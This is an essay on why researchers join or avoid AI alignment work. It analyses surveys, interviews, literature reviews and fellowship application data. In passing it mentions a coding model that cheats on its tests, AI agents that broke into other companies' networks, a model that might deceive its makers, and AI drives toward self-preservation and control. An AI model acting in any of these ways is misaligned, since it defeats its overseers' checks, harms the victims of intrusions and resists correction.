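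A doctoral student in machine learning who thinks alignment researchers spend their days predicting the apocalypse won't apply to join them, even if she would enjoy working out why a coding model cheats on its tests. Alarm could also draw people into the field. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Lambert (2026) wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that it was "some of the most extreme views of risk" that reached the masses, because "fear sells". Another student may encounter such a view for the first time and decide to work on the problem, even if what he read was inaccurate.

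The total number of applicants doesn't show how many people these distortions deter and how many they attract. Suppose a programme would have had 1,000 applicants, but caricatures put off 200 of them and alarm brings in 500 others. Its organisers see 1,300 applications and conclude that its public image is fine. If the missing 200 were mostly experienced researchers and the extra 500 mostly students, the programme has lost experienced applicants despite the higher total. Somebody would have to ask people who didn't apply to find the missing 200.

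### What Severin Field asked AI experts

The most relevant survey is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (January 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment research:

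| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| the alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI risk, which Field based on objections from earlier interviews. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least 20% must have agreed with both, which is reasonable, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. People who hold both views might well be put off by a caricature, but Field didn't ask whether anyone had considered working on safety.

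Field then compared people's familiarity with three concepts (the alignment problem, scalable oversight and instrumental convergence) with their agreement with three dismissive statements: that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who knew more about any of the concepts were less likely to agree with each statement, but the relationship was weak. The nine correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.30, so familiarity with a concept accounted for only 1% to 9% of the variation in agreement (the square of the correlation).

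The paper nevertheless concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. According to its appendix, a correlation of 0.22 between two of the statements barely reached statistical significance. Three of the nine correlations meet that standard, although the paper marks more of them as significant.

### A slip in the abstract

The abstract contains a clearer mistake. It says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would seek similar means, but 21% is the share who knew the idea fairly well or well. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. The true figure could be higher, because Field's published table combines the remaining 63% who had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it.

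The discussion section repeats the mistake and makes a similar one, saying that only 8% had heard of coherent extrapolated volition, when at least 23% had.

Some press reports changed thresholds in the same way when they covered the AI Impacts survey. Here a researcher did it to his own data in the abstract, the part of the paper that most people read. People who quote the abstract will repeat the error in good faith. The error makes AI experts look more ignorant of alignment research than they were, which suits anyone who thinks that sceptics just haven't read it.

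### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, better explanations could bring in people whom poor ones have kept out. But scepticism and unfamiliarity would also be correlated if scepticism caused the unfamiliarity. People who expect AI to remain a controllable tool have much less reason to read about scalable oversight than people who are worried about AI.

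A person's job can also explain both how well they know scalable oversight and whether they think we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can, against 41% of the others. The first group had only about 20 members, so 15% is three people. It probably included most of the safety researchers. Their average answers suggest that seven of them rated the statements. None of the seven can have agreed with this one, because their average was 1.29 on a scale where "agree" is 4, and a single 4 would have raised it to at least 1.43.

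Suppose all seven knew scalable oversight well. That leaves 13 people who knew it and weren't safety researchers, of whom three agreed:

3 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.23.

The gap narrows from 15% versus 41% to 23% versus 41%, a difference of about two people in a group of 13. A good part of the original gap may therefore exist only because safety researchers know their field's vocabulary and hold its usual opinions.

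People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Most people in machine learning do roughly this in their work. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting those drives.

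Field included a small experiment, which can avoid the problem of telling cause from effect. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of AI in the near future, or, as a control, a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant.

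Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews, but the experiment was also too small to find a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. On the statement that risks are overstated, the answers had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.19 points. If one compared the final answers of two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be

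1.96 × √(1.19²/22 + 1.19²/22) ≈ 0.70

points on a five-point scale. Field could narrow this by using each person's earlier answers, but he would still have had trouble detecting a shift of, say, a quarter of a point. And a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

The experiment also tested whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned, not whether a caricature makes them less willing to work on it. The survey's published comments are slightly more relevant to that question. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person wrote that AGI "will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". It is unclear whether this person thought the public had misunderstood safety researchers or thought the researchers believed this themselves. Only the second view would give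 someone a reason to avoid the researchers.

### What researchers told Vael Gates

Field's nine statements came from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The interviews are dated, since they took place before ChatGPT, but they include researchers' reasons for not working on alignment, which are rarely recorded.

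Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the argument valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, so people could accept the field's main argument once somebody explained it, even if they didn't know the field's name.

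A partly different group of 55 people told Gates whether they would consider working on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly said that they had different priorities and skills, that they would want to see examples of the problem in current systems, or that they weren't close enough to the forefront of AI research to be useful.

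Embarrassment about the field's image isn't among these common reasons, which is some evidence against the idea that caricatures keep people away. But Gates had just given the interviewees a serious version of the argument, and few people would tell a polite interviewer that the field sounds like a cult. Gates was also less likely to ask about working on alignment when someone had already rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, and those are the people most likely to have been put off by caricatures.

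People who want examples from current systems should find them more easily in 2026 than in 2022, when much of the case for alignment research concerned machines that didn't exist. They can now read about agents that broke into other companies' networks.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that, five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A conversation may persuade people better than Field's short texts did, because the other person can answer objections. But these results are self-reported, with no comparison group, and a lasting effect on people's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they became more concerned.

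Gates sensibly left AI safety out of the recruitment emails, but few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. One person also sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic check. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates tried to work out which researchers would become interested, called the process "messy" and gave up on publishing the full working.

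### When "AI safety" means only extinction

A researcher might also stay away because she thinks the field has no place for her work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude people who are committed to safety but approach it differently, could mislead the public about what the field does, and may make people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures.

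They support this with a literature review. They searched two large databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, and cut about 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that goes wrong when some of its training pictures are mislabeled. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior" and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

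People can do a great deal of safety research without believing that a catastrophe is coming. An engineer who makes medical software more reliable could reasonably call her work AI safety, but she may not know that.

The review can't show what share of the field is about existential risk, because its results depend on its search terms and sources. "Robust" is the standard word in machine learning for a method that tolerates noise, so a search for it will find many papers about noise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did keep only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI, but they left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023. They acknowledge these limits.

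A paper's topic also doesn't reliably show why its author wrote it. The review correctly counts interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as work on present systems. But two researchers could publish the same interpretability paper for different reasons, one to debug a product and the other because she fears that a future model will deceive its makers.

Journalists weren't the only ones who equated AI safety with preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that Wikipedia defines AI safety broadly, as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, but then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". They also quote the AI Alignment Forum, which says it exists mainly because misaligned AIs "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". That may be a fair account of why people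 started the forum, but a newcomer could easily think it describes everyone who works on AI safety.

The field's technical research agendas used to give newcomers a different impression than its informal writing did. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), no technical research agenda known at the time explicitly discussed existential risk at length, although there was plenty of informal writing about it. A student who read the agendas would have found mostly engineering problems, and would have come across extinction mainly in the forums.

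Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a plausible way for the field to lose recruits, but they don't count any actual cases. They also call existential risk a significant area of research, so they don't want the field to drop it. A description of AI safety that left out existential risk would mislead newcomers too, since many of their colleagues joined because of it.

### The culture newcomers find

Some people turn away from alignment research after an accurate look at it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its practices for recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Their example is an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, chooses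 a career to reduce risks from AI and ends up building language models at a tech company.

Ahmed and colleagues write that this story approximates a "very real" path. It probably does, but a story about a hypothetical student doesn't show how many people took that path. Their study describes how the community works but doesn't measure whom it loses.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct, responds that Ahmed's study is a rich description but sets no minimum standards for research. Without disputing Ahmed's account, the code would have researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check a close-knit group's claims. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to dividing people into an ethics camp and an alignment camp, but it too says that alignment researchers come largely from one community, whose members want to reduce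 existential risk.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Some of that suspicion may come from caricatures, but not all of it. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established researchers to conclude that its users were overconfident and knew little. More accurate press coverage wouldn't bring back researchers who left after reading those posts, so press coverage doesn't fully account for the field's trouble recruiting.

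Newcomers also face obstacles inside the field. According to Transformer, people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told the magazine that it is "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knows.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, found that those with technical backgrounds were more likely to undervalue research that collects data from people, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. A psychologist might therefore be poorly received even if she arrives with an accurate idea of the field. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written from inside the field, criticises its culture for rewarding the "lone genius" over people who start organisations and coordinate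 others.

The same culture has also attracted people. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with helping them decide to join. But people who read a few chapters and decided that alignment wasn't for them don't become prominent alignment researchers, so accounts like these leave them out.

### Applications before and after the resignations

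The best available numbers come from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years. By then the programme's admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's.

Growth on that scale suggests that caricatures haven't put newcomers off in general, but it doesn't show that alarm attracted them. ChatGPT came out at about the start of that period and drew people into every kind of AI work. Money and career prospects may also matter. MATS now pays fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing, and it says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security.

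At MATS, at least, the number of places limits entry more than the number of applicants does. Its summer 2026 group, the largest it had planned, had 120 fellows. If caricatures put off 500 people who would have applied, MATS would still have filled all 120 places, and the group would have been weaker only if some of the 500 were better than the people it accepted. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes months of applying for short-term safety jobs, mostly without success. This is one person's experience, but it shows that someone can want to join and still not get in.

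The public resignations of September and October 2026 might have provided a natural test of whether alarm recruits people. After Coxon's post, *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) described existential risk as "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" that everyone was suddenly talking about. If alarm does recruit people, applications should have jumped soon afterwards.

No good figures show whether they did. MATS stopped taking applications for its winter programme on 6 September, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates Coxon's post to 9 September, so application numbers for that round can't show any effect of the post. In the autumn, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) noted that many other programmes were also closed.

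Anthropic took applications until 22 November for a residency aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with no background in machine learning required. Caricatures of alignment research might put off experienced people like these. But even a large number of applications would be hard to interpret, because the residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In early December, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) described launching a course in San Francisco for people who wanted to found safety organisations. The organisers advertised it everywhere they could and "expected it to boom", but in two days they got five sign-ups, three of which were spam. After several days of active recruiting, they had 30 participants and were turning good people away. The slow start doesn't show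 that the resignations failed to attract anyone, since the course began a week after the organisers decided to run it and few people can travel to California at such short notice.

Later application rounds will allow a fairer comparison, but a higher total still won't show why more people applied, because AI itself advanced rapidly over the same months. Programmes could learn more by asking applicants when they first thought of applying and what prompted them. They would also need to ask similar questions of qualified people who never applied, and ask what they think alignment researchers do.
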